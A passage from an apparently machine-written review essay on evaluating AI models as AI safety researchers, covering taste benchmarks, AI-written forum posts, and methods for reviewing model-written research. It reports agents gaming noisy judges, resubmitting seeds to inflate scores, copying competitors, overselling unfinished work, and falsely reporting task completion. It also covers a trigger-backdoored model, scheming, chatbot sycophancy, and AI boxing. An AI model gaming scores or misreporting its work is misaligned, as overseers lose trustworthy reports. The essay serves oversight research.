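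TASTE compares two roles. In one prompt the model was an "expert AI-alignment research mentor" using its own taste, and in the other it had to predict a particular researcher's choices. Opus 5 scored 62% as a mentor and 51% when predicting, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46% and 52%. Averaged over all 19 models, both prompts gave about 52%. Every version gave the model a role, so the experiment can't show whether having one helped.

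Explaining the criteria seems to have mattered more. Fable 5 scored 46% without the instructions given to the human researchers and 60% with them. Adding examples of the researchers' past judgments raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Models given examples often relied on crude rules about an individual's habits, such as a dislike of synthetic data, and these rules wouldn't help them judge research for anyone else.

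### Guessing a paper's hidden experiments

A different kind of test, posted on LessWrong in July 2026, measured whether models could plan the rest of a safety study from its main finding. Claude Opus 4.8 listed the claims in four recent papers, then removed all but each paper's main claim. Seven models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments per paper, over four separate runs. Opus 4.8 counted an experiment hidden from the models as recovered if a proposal varied the same factor in the same way, whatever the predicted result.

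These are the average numbers recovered with 64 proposals:

| Subject of the paper | Hidden | Fable 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | All models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a description of desired values | 8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8 |
| Noticing text that someone else put in the model's answer | 12 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment during pretraining | 9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 7 |
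| Misalignment that appears only with certain cues | 7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2 |

Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the more capable Fable 5 on every paper, though the differences were within the variation between runs. Results varied more between papers than between models.

In the hardest paper, researchers had trained a model on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. The trained model behaved well in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The models being tested guessed that the researchers would vary the proportion of bad recipes and try to remove the problem with further safety training. They missed five experiments on inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behavior so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. The score of 2 out of 7 therefore comes mostly from failing to connect the problem to inoculation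 prompting, and is weaker evidence of a general weakness than it appears.

Even after seeing one of the inoculation results, models only sometimes guessed the most similar remaining experiment, and they never found two of the others in 35 runs. The author accepted that the prompt may have discouraged them from bringing in another technique, because it asked for experiments grounded in the paper's own models, data and methods. The prompt also told every model that it was an expert machine-learning safety researcher, so this study, too, didn't test models without a role.

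The benchmark's author had excluded Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 from the combined total for the pretraining paper because both responded that they recognized it. A critic building a similar benchmark pointed out that Haiku 4.5 came out two months before the paper and that Sonnet 4.6's training data ended too early to include it. The author agreed that the recognition was probably false, and ran another check by asking all seven models to name each paper's authors. None could name any for the pretraining paper. For the others, the correct guesses were mostly common surnames or people known for closely related earlier work. The critic suggested that asking what each paper found would be a better check, since a model could give a result without being able to name the authors.

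The critic's larger worries, which are harder to answer, were that the prompts might not have drawn out the models' full ability and that four papers with a few runs each were too small a sample. The count of hidden experiments also depended on which model made the list, since GPT-5.5 split the same kind of paper into 1.2 to 1.5 times as many claims as Opus 4.8 did.

### Predicting research and proposing it

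A model can predict the experiments researchers ran without proposing the ones they should have run. Researchers choose experiments partly for reasons unrelated to their value, such as available data, a deadline or a technique the team already knows, and they also leave out good ones.

For the recipe paper, GPT-5.5 proposed reversing the dataset, so that the fish recipes were harmless and the others poisonous. This would show whether the effect depends on fish or on any feature that separates good examples from bad ones. Sonnet 4.6 proposed giving the trained model to testers who hadn't seen the data to find out whether they could discover the trigger, which a laboratory would want to know before relying on such testers. Both proposals scored zero because the paper contained neither experiment, while a routine suggestion to change the proportion of bad recipes scored a point.

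The number of guesses makes the difference larger. A model that lists 64 experiments and recovers five has also produced 59 others, which might be excellent or useless. The test doesn't measure whether the model could tell which five to run first, and a team with limited computing time would need to know that.

Prediction still has some value as a test, because human choices contain information about which experiments are worthwhile. Reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' study of general AI research gave lower ratings to proposals that resembled no later paper. The models in the study reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in later papers, and making the group of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap. Memorization doesn't seem to have inflated the scores, because models trained before those papers appeared matched more of them than newer models that might have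 seen them.

A December 2025 benchmark tested whether models could predict which of 38 reinforcement learning papers gained citations fastest in their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared summaries of the papers in pairs, and all were poor at predicting the order. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the full introductions and methods, the correlation rose to 0.525, but those sections often discuss the results. The benchmark had no human scores for comparison. Papers also gain citations faster when many people can build on them quickly, which may not be true of a careful negative result about a safety method.

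### Choosing experiments with feedback

Jaffe and Sherburn measured what happened when models chose experiments, rather than relying on preferences or citations. Their eight tasks covered AI research and development, including selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed copy of Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. This kept programming skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

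Twenty-four experts first spent 4 to 16 hours reviewing the relevant literature, then worked under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments. The model was compared with the best human attempt on each task. Since each expert worked on only one area, that was usually the best of about three people's attempts, not the best of 24.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

m = C_expert / C_model

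Each C is the computing time needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 20, m is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn combined the results across runs and tasks with a geometric mean.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between tasks. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

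This efficiency came from skillful use of known methods. Another model classified 540 of the submissions that models chose as their final answers and found none with a component new to the literature. Among the experts' submissions, about 72% combined published components, 8% changed one substantially, and none contained a new one. The lack of invention may therefore be due as much to these tasks as to the models.

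The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This might lower a leaderboard score by a few points, but in a safety evaluation it could lead a team to trust a defense that had scored well only by chance.

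### Why the results differ

Newer models can't explain the whole contrast between the two results. Opus 5.5 came out after the TASTE experiments, but Claude Opus 5 took both tests. It did no better than guessing on TASTE, yet it was about as efficient as the best experts on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12.

Feedback probably explains part of the difference. In TasteVal, a model could try an idea, see a score within minutes and change course. In TASTE, it had to judge a four-month project from a short description, without feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback on those four tasks by hiding the scoring method and the scores. The multiplier of Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so these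 figures understate how well the models would compare with people under equal conditions. Opus 5 partly made up for the missing scores by building its own tests from public data, which is harder to do when nobody can observe the relevant outcome, such as whether a future model will scheme.

The tests also required different skills. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the model a problem and a measure of success, and they say they didn't test the choice of problem. TASTE partly tested this, because its instructions told researchers to weigh the research question and the approach about equally, unless one mattered more for the topic. A model can be very good at lowering the error on a fixed task and still be unable to judge which of two safety questions matters more.

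TASTE's standard may be partly wrong. In TasteVal, the better score is measured on the trained model, but a proposal preferred in TASTE might have failed if someone had carried it out. NLP researchers overrated AI ideas until they saw the results, and safety researchers judging proposals in ten minutes could make similar mistakes. A model that disagreed with them would lose points even when it was right. I think such mistakes explain less of the contrast than feedback does, because the clearest errors in TASTE, such as favoring the more literal answer to a question, look like the models' errors rather than the researchers'.

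None of these tests covers conceptual questions, such as what should count as scheming. TASTE's proposals were all for empirical projects. Baig and colleagues say the closest work to theirs is a dataset by Cooper and colleagues, in which experts rate conceptual arguments that have no checkable answer. No experiment can score such an argument within minutes, so a model would lack the feedback that probably helped it most in TasteVal.

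## Reports from researchers and forums

Most of the evidence about conceptual safety work comes from people describing what happened when they used a model for it. These reports are not a representative sample, because people are more likely to write about a striking success or failure than an unremarkable session, and companies choose which figures about themselves to publish. The reports also lack controls, since hardly anyone repeats the work without the model or without the role they gave it.

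### AI-written submissions to safety forums

LessWrong, where some of the proposals to simulate researchers first appeared, receives a lot of AI-written text from newcomers. The moderator Raemon reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" that they believed they had discovered while talking to a language model. Their evidence usually came from prompting the model to play an AI that was becoming aware, so they were reporting the persona's behavior as a discovery.

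Another moderator later estimated that LessWrong received about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and linked to 12 from the previous 12 hours. Moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, because evaluating every idea would have taken many hours. A user who searched the public list of rejections found only about 12 manual ones for AI writing in six months. Software had made the vast majority of the rejections. At a dozen a day, LessWrong would have received about 340 such posts in February 2026, compared with the 507 posts it accepted that month.

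These figures measure the volume of AI text better than the quality of its ideas. Moderators and software reject posts largely for how they read, so the count includes any post that expressed a sound idea in chatbot prose. The same user complained that people doing automated alignment research would have to produce good work and then persuade readers to look at it despite its origin. The moderator replied that current models couldn't produce such research, or at least not cheaply enough to matter. Within months, results from Anthropic's agents had made that judgment out of date for problems with a numerical score.

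AI-generated posts also burden readers. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader of this effective altruism forum describes finding 15 to 20 posts a day, most with long, vague titles. The reader found that long, complicated posts by brand-new users with no upvotes were usually fully AI-generated. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance, but their posts look much the same as AI-generated ones in a list.

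### Rules about who wrote the text

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) originally let established users write with AI help if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. They had to spend at least one minute per 50 words. A later note barred first-time writers from including any AI text.

In March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* introduced a rule that AI text, including a person's draft that a model has substantially revised, must go in a marked block that names the model. Software rejects posts that score too high for unlabeled AI text, including those by established users. Authors may still use facts and arguments they developed with a model if they write them up themselves.

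The moderators adopted the rule because they regard a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a model wrote a confident claim, a reader who asks the author about it may find that the author isn't confident of it. The rule therefore governs who writes a post and leaves readers to judge whether its ideas are sound.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts, which a model had helped turn from dictation into prose. A moderator found that all four posts Nanda had linked scored zero on the detector. The detector evidently misses AI help when a skilled author controls the result.

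A forum's approval doesn't prove that a post is sound, either. LessWrong's moderators promoted a post on solar storms whose author had used a model for research. An expert later judged its plasma physics to be mostly wrong. A moderator who had defended the promotion then tentatively conceded that the post had more errors than he would have wanted, but he still thought its main claim was fine. People make such errors without AI, so the case is stronger evidence that general readers struggle to spot them than that models often cause them.

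### How a conversation produces conviction

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, is addressed to people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot. Typically, the model has confirmed the breakthrough in a conversation of more than eight turns, or with its memory of earlier chats switched on, and the user hasn't published peer-reviewed research in the area. The theory often combines several fields and contains newly coined terms and words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence". The model may also have told the user that having doubts shows the idea is valid.

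A post that LessWrong rejected as AI-generated, *Is Intelligence a Process Rather Than an Entity?*, has several of these features. It describes intelligence as a flow that arises from "connections, interactions, and recursion", proposes "fractal cognition" at every scale from neurons to societies, and calls for a different approach to building general AI. Its key ideas include no measurement that could come out differently if intelligence were not a flow.

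Checking for this vocabulary catches only the crudest imitations. Text that uses the field's real terms, like the vague framework proposal described earlier, would pass the check and could be just as empty.

A long conversation can make someone more confident without giving them any new reason to be. The user's messages show what kind of collaborator they hope for, and post-training has made the model more likely to give replies that people approve of. Each enthusiastic reply becomes part of the text the model continues, which makes further enthusiasm more likely. One person began treating a chatbot as conscious, at first only as a hypothesis, and later had a psychotic episode. They recalled asking leading questions and getting leading responses.

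Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of these ideas are good, and that the model praises 95% of good ideas and 90% of bad ones. Five approving replies, even if independent, would raise the chance that an idea is good only to about 1.3%. A user who thinks the model praises just 30% of bad ideas would put the chance at 76% after the same five replies. An expert persona could make users overestimate the chance even more, because praise from "a leading alignment researcher" sounds more informative than praise from a chatbot, although the same model produces both.

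Criticism doesn't easily undo the effect. Eggsyntax warns that a user who gets a critical answer from a second model will be tempted to show it to the first, which will probably produce reasons to dismiss it. Telling the first model to be brutal may not help, since the aggressive reviewer prompt in Ho and colleagues' experiment made models stricter but, on average, no better at judging.

Eggsyntax says that many more people have been fooled into thinking they made a breakthrough than have really made one, but gives no count of either. The warning is also mostly about people without research experience. Eggsyntax says an idea shouldn't be dismissed just because a model was involved, and points out that scientists already use models to brainstorm and design experiments.

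### Accounts from working researchers

Experts are better able to notice an empty answer. In 2024 Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical and philosophical questions, compared using models for that work with using them for programming. The tasks seemed similar because both involve turning ordinary language into something formal. Demski could get working code by repeatedly pointing out problems to the model, but wrote of technical safety questions, "I just get garbage."

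Claude agreed with whatever Demski said and summarized it, without adding new insights or useful criticism. When it did attempt a structured argument, the argument was usually wrong. It also kept recommending Constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic had used to train it, as the solution to whatever alignment problem they were discussing. On niche topics, models supplied references that looked plausible but usually didn't exist.

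Demski hadn't run a controlled comparison, and suggested that the contrast might instead arise because models help beginners more than experts and Demski was less skilled at programming than at safety research. A reader added that much safety work is ordinary machine learning or mathematics, where the complaint might not apply. The account is dated, because most of it concerns versions of Claude before Claude 3. But it fits the later difference between TasteVal and TASTE, since code gives quicker feedback than a philosophical argument.

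More favorable accounts tend to describe models as helping with research rather than supplying the ideas. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit credited Claude with writing two posts, one of which presents a layered conceptual model of language models' "psychology". A LessWrong reader said that Kulveit's posts written with AI were almost always valuable. Another reader guessed that Kulveit had edited Claude's text very little because he had already contributed so much in conversation. If so, Claude may have written most of the sentences while Kulveit supplied most of the thinking, though outsiders can't tell whether that is what happened.

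One LessWrong user tried something close to an expert persona, asking a model what a "prosaic" alignment researcher, who expects to work with roughly today's AI methods, might think of a draft. The user thought the draft was much better afterwards but didn't publish it. Useful criticism may often lead to improvements that other people never see. A plain request for objections might have worked just as well.

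A model has also written a safety paper that passed a form of review. Trehan's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at autonomous research, one of which led to a paper on how stronger alignment can break a method of detecting jailbreaks. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI involvement, accepted the paper. Acceptance there shows that a model can produce a presentable paper, which is a lower standard than producing results that other safety researchers build on.

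No safety expert in these accounts credits a model with a new conceptual idea. The accounts may undercount such ideas, because LessWrong authors don't have to disclose that an argument they restate in their own words came from a model, and they may prefer to take the credit.

### What agents say about their work

Agents that run experiments create a different problem, because people can misjudge their results. Ryan Greenblatt reported in 2026 that agents oversell unfinished work. At Arcadia Impact, agents had resubmitted the same text to exploit a noisy judge, and researchers also misjudged whole runs.

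In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as a color, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in a missing member. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well. The team then examined "check-ins", made by copying an agent's conversation partway through and asking the copy what it is trying to achieve. A judge model scores how well the stated goal and the agent's behavior match what the researcher wanted. One agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted near-identical settings more than ten times in a row to exploit that noise.

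A researcher also made the opposite mistake and dismissed the second run of the blog-post task. Only the check-ins drew attention to the agent that had started collecting real data. Arcadia's team warns that agents could lie in a check-in. A reader added that the agents' several hundred submissions are better evidence because they record behavior, whereas an agent asked a direct question may tailor its answer to the person asking.

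The agents' writing also became harder to follow as runs went on. Late in one successful run, a submission's title included the phrase "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". A person who can't follow such reports has to rely on the score or on another model's summary.

Another reader had similar trouble when Claude Fable was developing an algorithm that redraws images as polygons. The prompt explained that the true goal was performance on a hidden test set and that the visible score was only a proxy, but the agent's last 13 submissions differed only in their random seeds, apparently in an attempt to raise the visible score by luck.

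The newest models still need supervision. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) summarizes a November test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee. The tasks came from one organization and weren't specifically about safety, but they are closer to everyday research than exam questions are.

### Estimates from inside Anthropic

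According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so its accuracy depends on how well those models distinguish leading a project from assisting with it.

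The figure covers AI research and development in general, not alignment specifically. AI's share can also rise without AI taking over any work that people used to lead. Suppose people lead 100 tasks on a team. If agents take on 35 small tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, the agents' share is 26%, although people still lead the same 100. The added work might be valuable, but the percentage doesn't measure its value.

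Outsiders have had limited ways to check claims like this. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

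Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research guesses that speeding up everyone's work about five times would be enough. If so, a true fourfold speedup would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace, so employees who report being four times as productive may be describing something other than a fourfold speedup.

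These reports reveal problems that short experiments would miss, such as a user growing more convinced over a long conversation or agents' notes becoming unreadable after hours of work. They can't show whether a persona improves safety research, because nobody reran the newcomers' conversations, Demski's sessions or Arcadia's experiments with only the assigned role changed.

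## How to evaluate safety research written by a model

Arcadia's researchers misjudged two of their own runs even though they had full records of what the agents did. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues of the UK government's AI Security Institute argued that errors in automated research could become harder to catch and far more harmful. They fear that AI agents will assemble a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

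### The argument that reviewers will miss the errors

Bowkis and colleagues start from the intended output of an automated alignment program, which they call an overall safety assessment. It is an estimate, based on all the available evidence, of the probability that the next model is not scheming. A company would use this estimate to decide whether to deploy the model, which might then help assess its successor.

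The studies behind the estimate measure proxies, so someone has to judge how much each result implies about the real case. This judgment is hard to supervise, so Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents that learn from people's judgments will repeat people's systematic mistakes.

Someone also has to combine the studies, and this can go wrong even if each study is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of scheming is 20% before any tests. A model that isn't scheming passes every test, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming model would also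 pass every test. Ten passes then lower the chance of scheming only to about 1 in 41.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes like this, but in alignment the first clear sign of one could be serious harm from a deployed model.

Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research should be harder to spot:

1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
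2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
3. Agents share weights and training data, so their errors are more alike than those of separate human researchers.
4. Agents can write far more papers than people, which makes it harder to trace what the papers have in common.
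5. A method for aligning superhuman AI might depend on arguments that no person can follow.

The last reason concerns future systems. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Evaluators could recognize these failures because they knew that no honest solution existed, but a reviewer of a new safety argument usually has no such knowledge beforehand.

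### Judging the output and judging the process

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a paper, from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same details would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a code review that catches innocent mistakes may miss bugs that an employee has deliberately hidden, so the reviewer also needs some idea of what the employee was trying to do.

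Audits of research can be much more accurate when they include records of the research process. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden methodological failures in AI research systems. Audits that used only the finished paper were correct 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. Audits that also used files from the research process were correct 81.5% of the time. *FARS* (2026), which presents an automated research system, therefore combined expert reviews of the system's papers with an audit of the source files. A paper can cite work that doesn't exist or describe a method that differs from the code, and reviewers who see only the text may not notice.

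Carlsmith also compares much empirical alignment work to what he calls "normal science", such as physics or biology. Experiments constrain the ideas, competing explanations make different predictions, and people can check the mathematics. Scientists have a good record of judging such work. People have a weaker record of judging conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, because they mostly have to evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and their disagreements persist.

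Empirical work could still help with conceptual questions by testing the methods people use to evaluate answers to them. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not at level three. They could train a model on level one and test it on level two. The result would be evidence about how well the model would do on level three after training on the first two levels. This wouldn't work with a model that deliberately behaved well only on problems people could grade.

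Carlsmith accepts that building a safety case is partly a conceptual task, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues reach different conclusions from Carlsmith, but they expect some of the most dangerous errors in this same step. A reviewer can therefore be confident that an experiment was sound and still be unsure what it implies for the next model.

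### Leike's more hopeful view

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that researchers can avoid having to align a superintelligence themselves by building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They should be able to understand its work because the work would be at their level and in their field. Where no natural score exists, they could write a scoring guide, let agents optimize against it, and revise it until it is hard to exploit. Agents with poor taste could try many ideas, and researchers would then pick out the interesting results and have the agents replicate them many times.

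Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied under the post that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. A field that relied on one model, or a few similar ones, would lose much of this protection. Pfau added that reviewers can't isolate a project's many small judgment calls and check each one.

Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to change the agents' instructions when they noticed a pattern. He also thought most of the small judgment calls don't matter much. His answer works only if people notice the pattern, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt they will. Replication doesn't solve the problem either, because if every copy of a model misreads the same ambiguous transcript, every replication will reach the same wrong answer.

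Leike's view has the most support where researchers already have a good measure of success. He reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though its research on supervising such work focused on them for much of the year. But how often reviewers miss errors is partly an empirical question, and a team can measure it while evaluating an ordinary proposal.

### Checking a single proposal

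The following procedure is for a team that has received a research idea from a model and wants to know whether to pursue it.

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Restate the idea as a claim, assumptions and a test | Pastiche with nothing to test |
| Search for earlier work | An old idea under a new name |
| Compare blind with the no-persona baseline | Credit given to the role for what the model would have done anyway |
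| Plant known errors | Reviewers who miss flaws or object to everything |
| Run the cheapest experiment that could refute the idea | A plausible idea that is wrong |
| Repeat on a held-out test | A result that depends on reward hacking or on one set of data |
| Score again after execution | High ratings based on what reviewers expected to happen |

Suppose a model with an expert persona makes this invented proposal:

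> Keep a powerful AI system on an isolated computer, and let it communicate with its operators only by giving short answers to their questions.

The word "short" is too vague to test. If operators allow k possible answers, each answer carries at most log₂ k bits of information. That maximum is one bit for a yes-or-no answer, about 10 for a choice from 1,000 options, and about 475 for 100 characters of lowercase letters and spaces. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry 1,000 bits, so operators can limit the total only if they also limit the number of questions.

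A testable version could look like this:

- Claim: operators who receive only a choice from a fixed list will act on fewer harmful answers than operators who also receive an explanation, and the system will remain useful.
- Assumptions: the answers are the system's only influence on the outside world, operators can check an answer before acting on it, and the questions worth asking have short answers.
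- Test: give people some correct and some incorrect answers, with or without explanations, and compare their decisions.

The assumption about checking answers is especially important because even a one-bit answer, such as "yes" to "Is the next model safe to deploy?", can decide a large question. If operators can't check that answer, limiting its length gives them little protection.

A person should write this version and record anything they had to add. If the person invents a test that the original lacked, the test is that person's contribution. For the vague framework proposal described at the start, the person would have to invent nearly everything.

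The idea of isolating an AI system is old. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) proposed rules for building secure environments in which researchers could study AI systems. It treats "AI boxing", "AI containment" and "AI confinement" as names for the same thing, so a search for only one of them could miss relevant work. The team should also search for "oracle", a common name for an AI that only answers questions, and for plain descriptions of the method. The general proposal would fail the novelty test, but a particular limit on answers, or an experiment to measure its effect, might be new.

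### Comparing the proposal with the baseline

Xiao and colleagues found that a role can make an answer seem more expert without making it more accurate. To find out whether the persona contributed anything, the team should therefore run the no-persona baseline with the same number of attempts and put all the proposals into one format, as Si and colleagues did before their blind review. Whoever reformats the proposals must change only the style, since adding a missing control condition would hide a real difference between them.

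One proposal from each version is too few to compare, because a model's answers vary between attempts. If the team collects 20 from each, and the isolated question-answering system appears 12 times with the expert persona and 11 times without it, the model would probably have suggested the idea without the persona. The persona might still have improved the details, so reviewers should also compare the assumptions and tests in the two sets.

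### Testing the reviewers

A favorable review is useful only if the reviewer would have noticed a serious flaw. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet et al., 2026) measured this by planting 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or the general argument, and ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle mathematical error might flip the sign of a minor term, while a blatant numerical one might make percentages add up to more than 100. The reviewers also received clean copies, which gave a count of false alarms.

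They tested three models with a one-sentence request to write a report as if they were journal referees, and again with 978 lines of detailed reviewing instructions. On the astrophysics papers, these were the shares of planted errors the models caught:

| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

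When the one-sentence request gave all three models the same referee role, the best caught five times as many errors as the worst. Detailed instructions helped the two weaker reviewers but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test a request without the role, so the experiment can't show whether the role helped.

Tools also helped in astrophysics. The team's own system, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors there, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had covered that literature better. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

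Errors of omission seem especially hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important information. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. One was the removal of statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and about whether the authors had reported every measure. A missing control condition in a safety experiment is the same type of error, so reviewers need a list of what a proposal must contain as well as a request to find mistakes in the text.

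Litvak also found that running the same model three times didn't reveal additional errors, but combining different models did. This gives some support to the worry about shared errors, and suggests that a team should use models from different companies before adding more personas to one model. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the others were correct.

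The team could prepare several altered copies of the containment proposal's experimental plan. In one, both groups would receive explanations, so the experiment would no longer test the claim. Another would omit the sentence requiring that participants not know which answers are wrong. Reviewers would receive these copies mixed with unaltered ones and other proposals.

The results would show how much to trust a pass. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of serious flaws and wrongly reject 10% of sound plans. If half the plans they receive have a serious flaw, the chance that a plan they pass still has one is

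(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%

The team needs to plant many errors to estimate reliably how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch seven out of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Even a large test may be too optimistic, because natural errors can be harder to find than planted ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which no model found more than 21.1% of 91 real errors that the papers' authors had confirmed. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason to include some real errors from past projects.

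### Trying to refute the idea

The cheapest useful experiment for the containment proposal can use an ordinary model. Researchers could recruit 200 people to answer harmless factual questions with the model's help, and replace some of its answers with wrong ones. Half the participants would see only the model's chosen option, and half would also see a persuasive explanation for it.

Suppose each person sees one wrong answer, and 40% accept it when it comes with an explanation. If the proposal predicts that only 20% will accept it without one, the standard error of the difference is

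√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 6.3 percentage points

so a real drop of 20 points would probably be visible. If acceptance hardly fell, the claim would have failed in an easy case, and the team could stop before building anything expensive.

The experiment also needs to include correct answers. If people who see no explanations reject right and wrong answers equally often, the limit has made them more suspicious but no better at judging, and the system has lost much of its usefulness. The aggressive reviewer prompt had the same problem with research proposals.

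A good result would support only the part of the claim about people's decisions. It wouldn't show that the computer was isolated, or that operators could judge answers from a system much more capable than they are. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this gap between the proxy and the real case, and a larger sample wouldn't close it.

If the idea passes the first test, the team should repeat the test with new questions, new participants and a different model. Someone who didn't help develop the answer format should choose the questions. If the team changes the format after seeing these results, it needs another set of questions. Chen and colleagues kept a benchmark and behavioral audits out of their agents' optimization for the same reason.

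Finally, reviewers who don't know where the idea came from should score the finished project and compare the scores with their original ones. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, scores fell more for AI ideas than for human ideas at this stage. The reviewers should also receive the code, the data and a list of changes to the plan, because a change can alter what was tested. For example, if operators turned out to need long follow-up conversations, the team would no longer have tested a system that gives only short answers.

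### Ideas that no cheap experiment can refute

Some proposals are mainly conceptual, such as a new definition of scheming or an argument about how to combine safety evidence. The steps before the experiment still apply, but reviewers may have no result to check their judgment against. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practicing on questions whose answers someone else already knows. For example, non-experts could use AI help to judge a technical argument that experts can already evaluate. If the help often leads them to the wrong verdict, reviewers have little reason to trust it on arguments that experts find difficult.

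Evaluators could also use research that people completed after the model's training data ended. They could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a project and ask it to continue the work. Reviewers would have to judge the agent's work on its merits, not by its resemblance to what the humans did.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This could test whether reviewers notice a mistaken assumption shared by several papers, which they might miss when reading each paper separately. These exercises measure how reliable a review method is, but they can't settle a question on which all the experts are wrong, as most physicists were about the aether.

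### The missing experiment on personas

No published experiment appears to have had experts compare safety research from the same model with and without a persona. Two studies from other areas come close. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) gave a coding agent files about four named experts, some drawn from the experts' public work and others from the model's memory. The study also included a version with a one-line persona and one with no persona.

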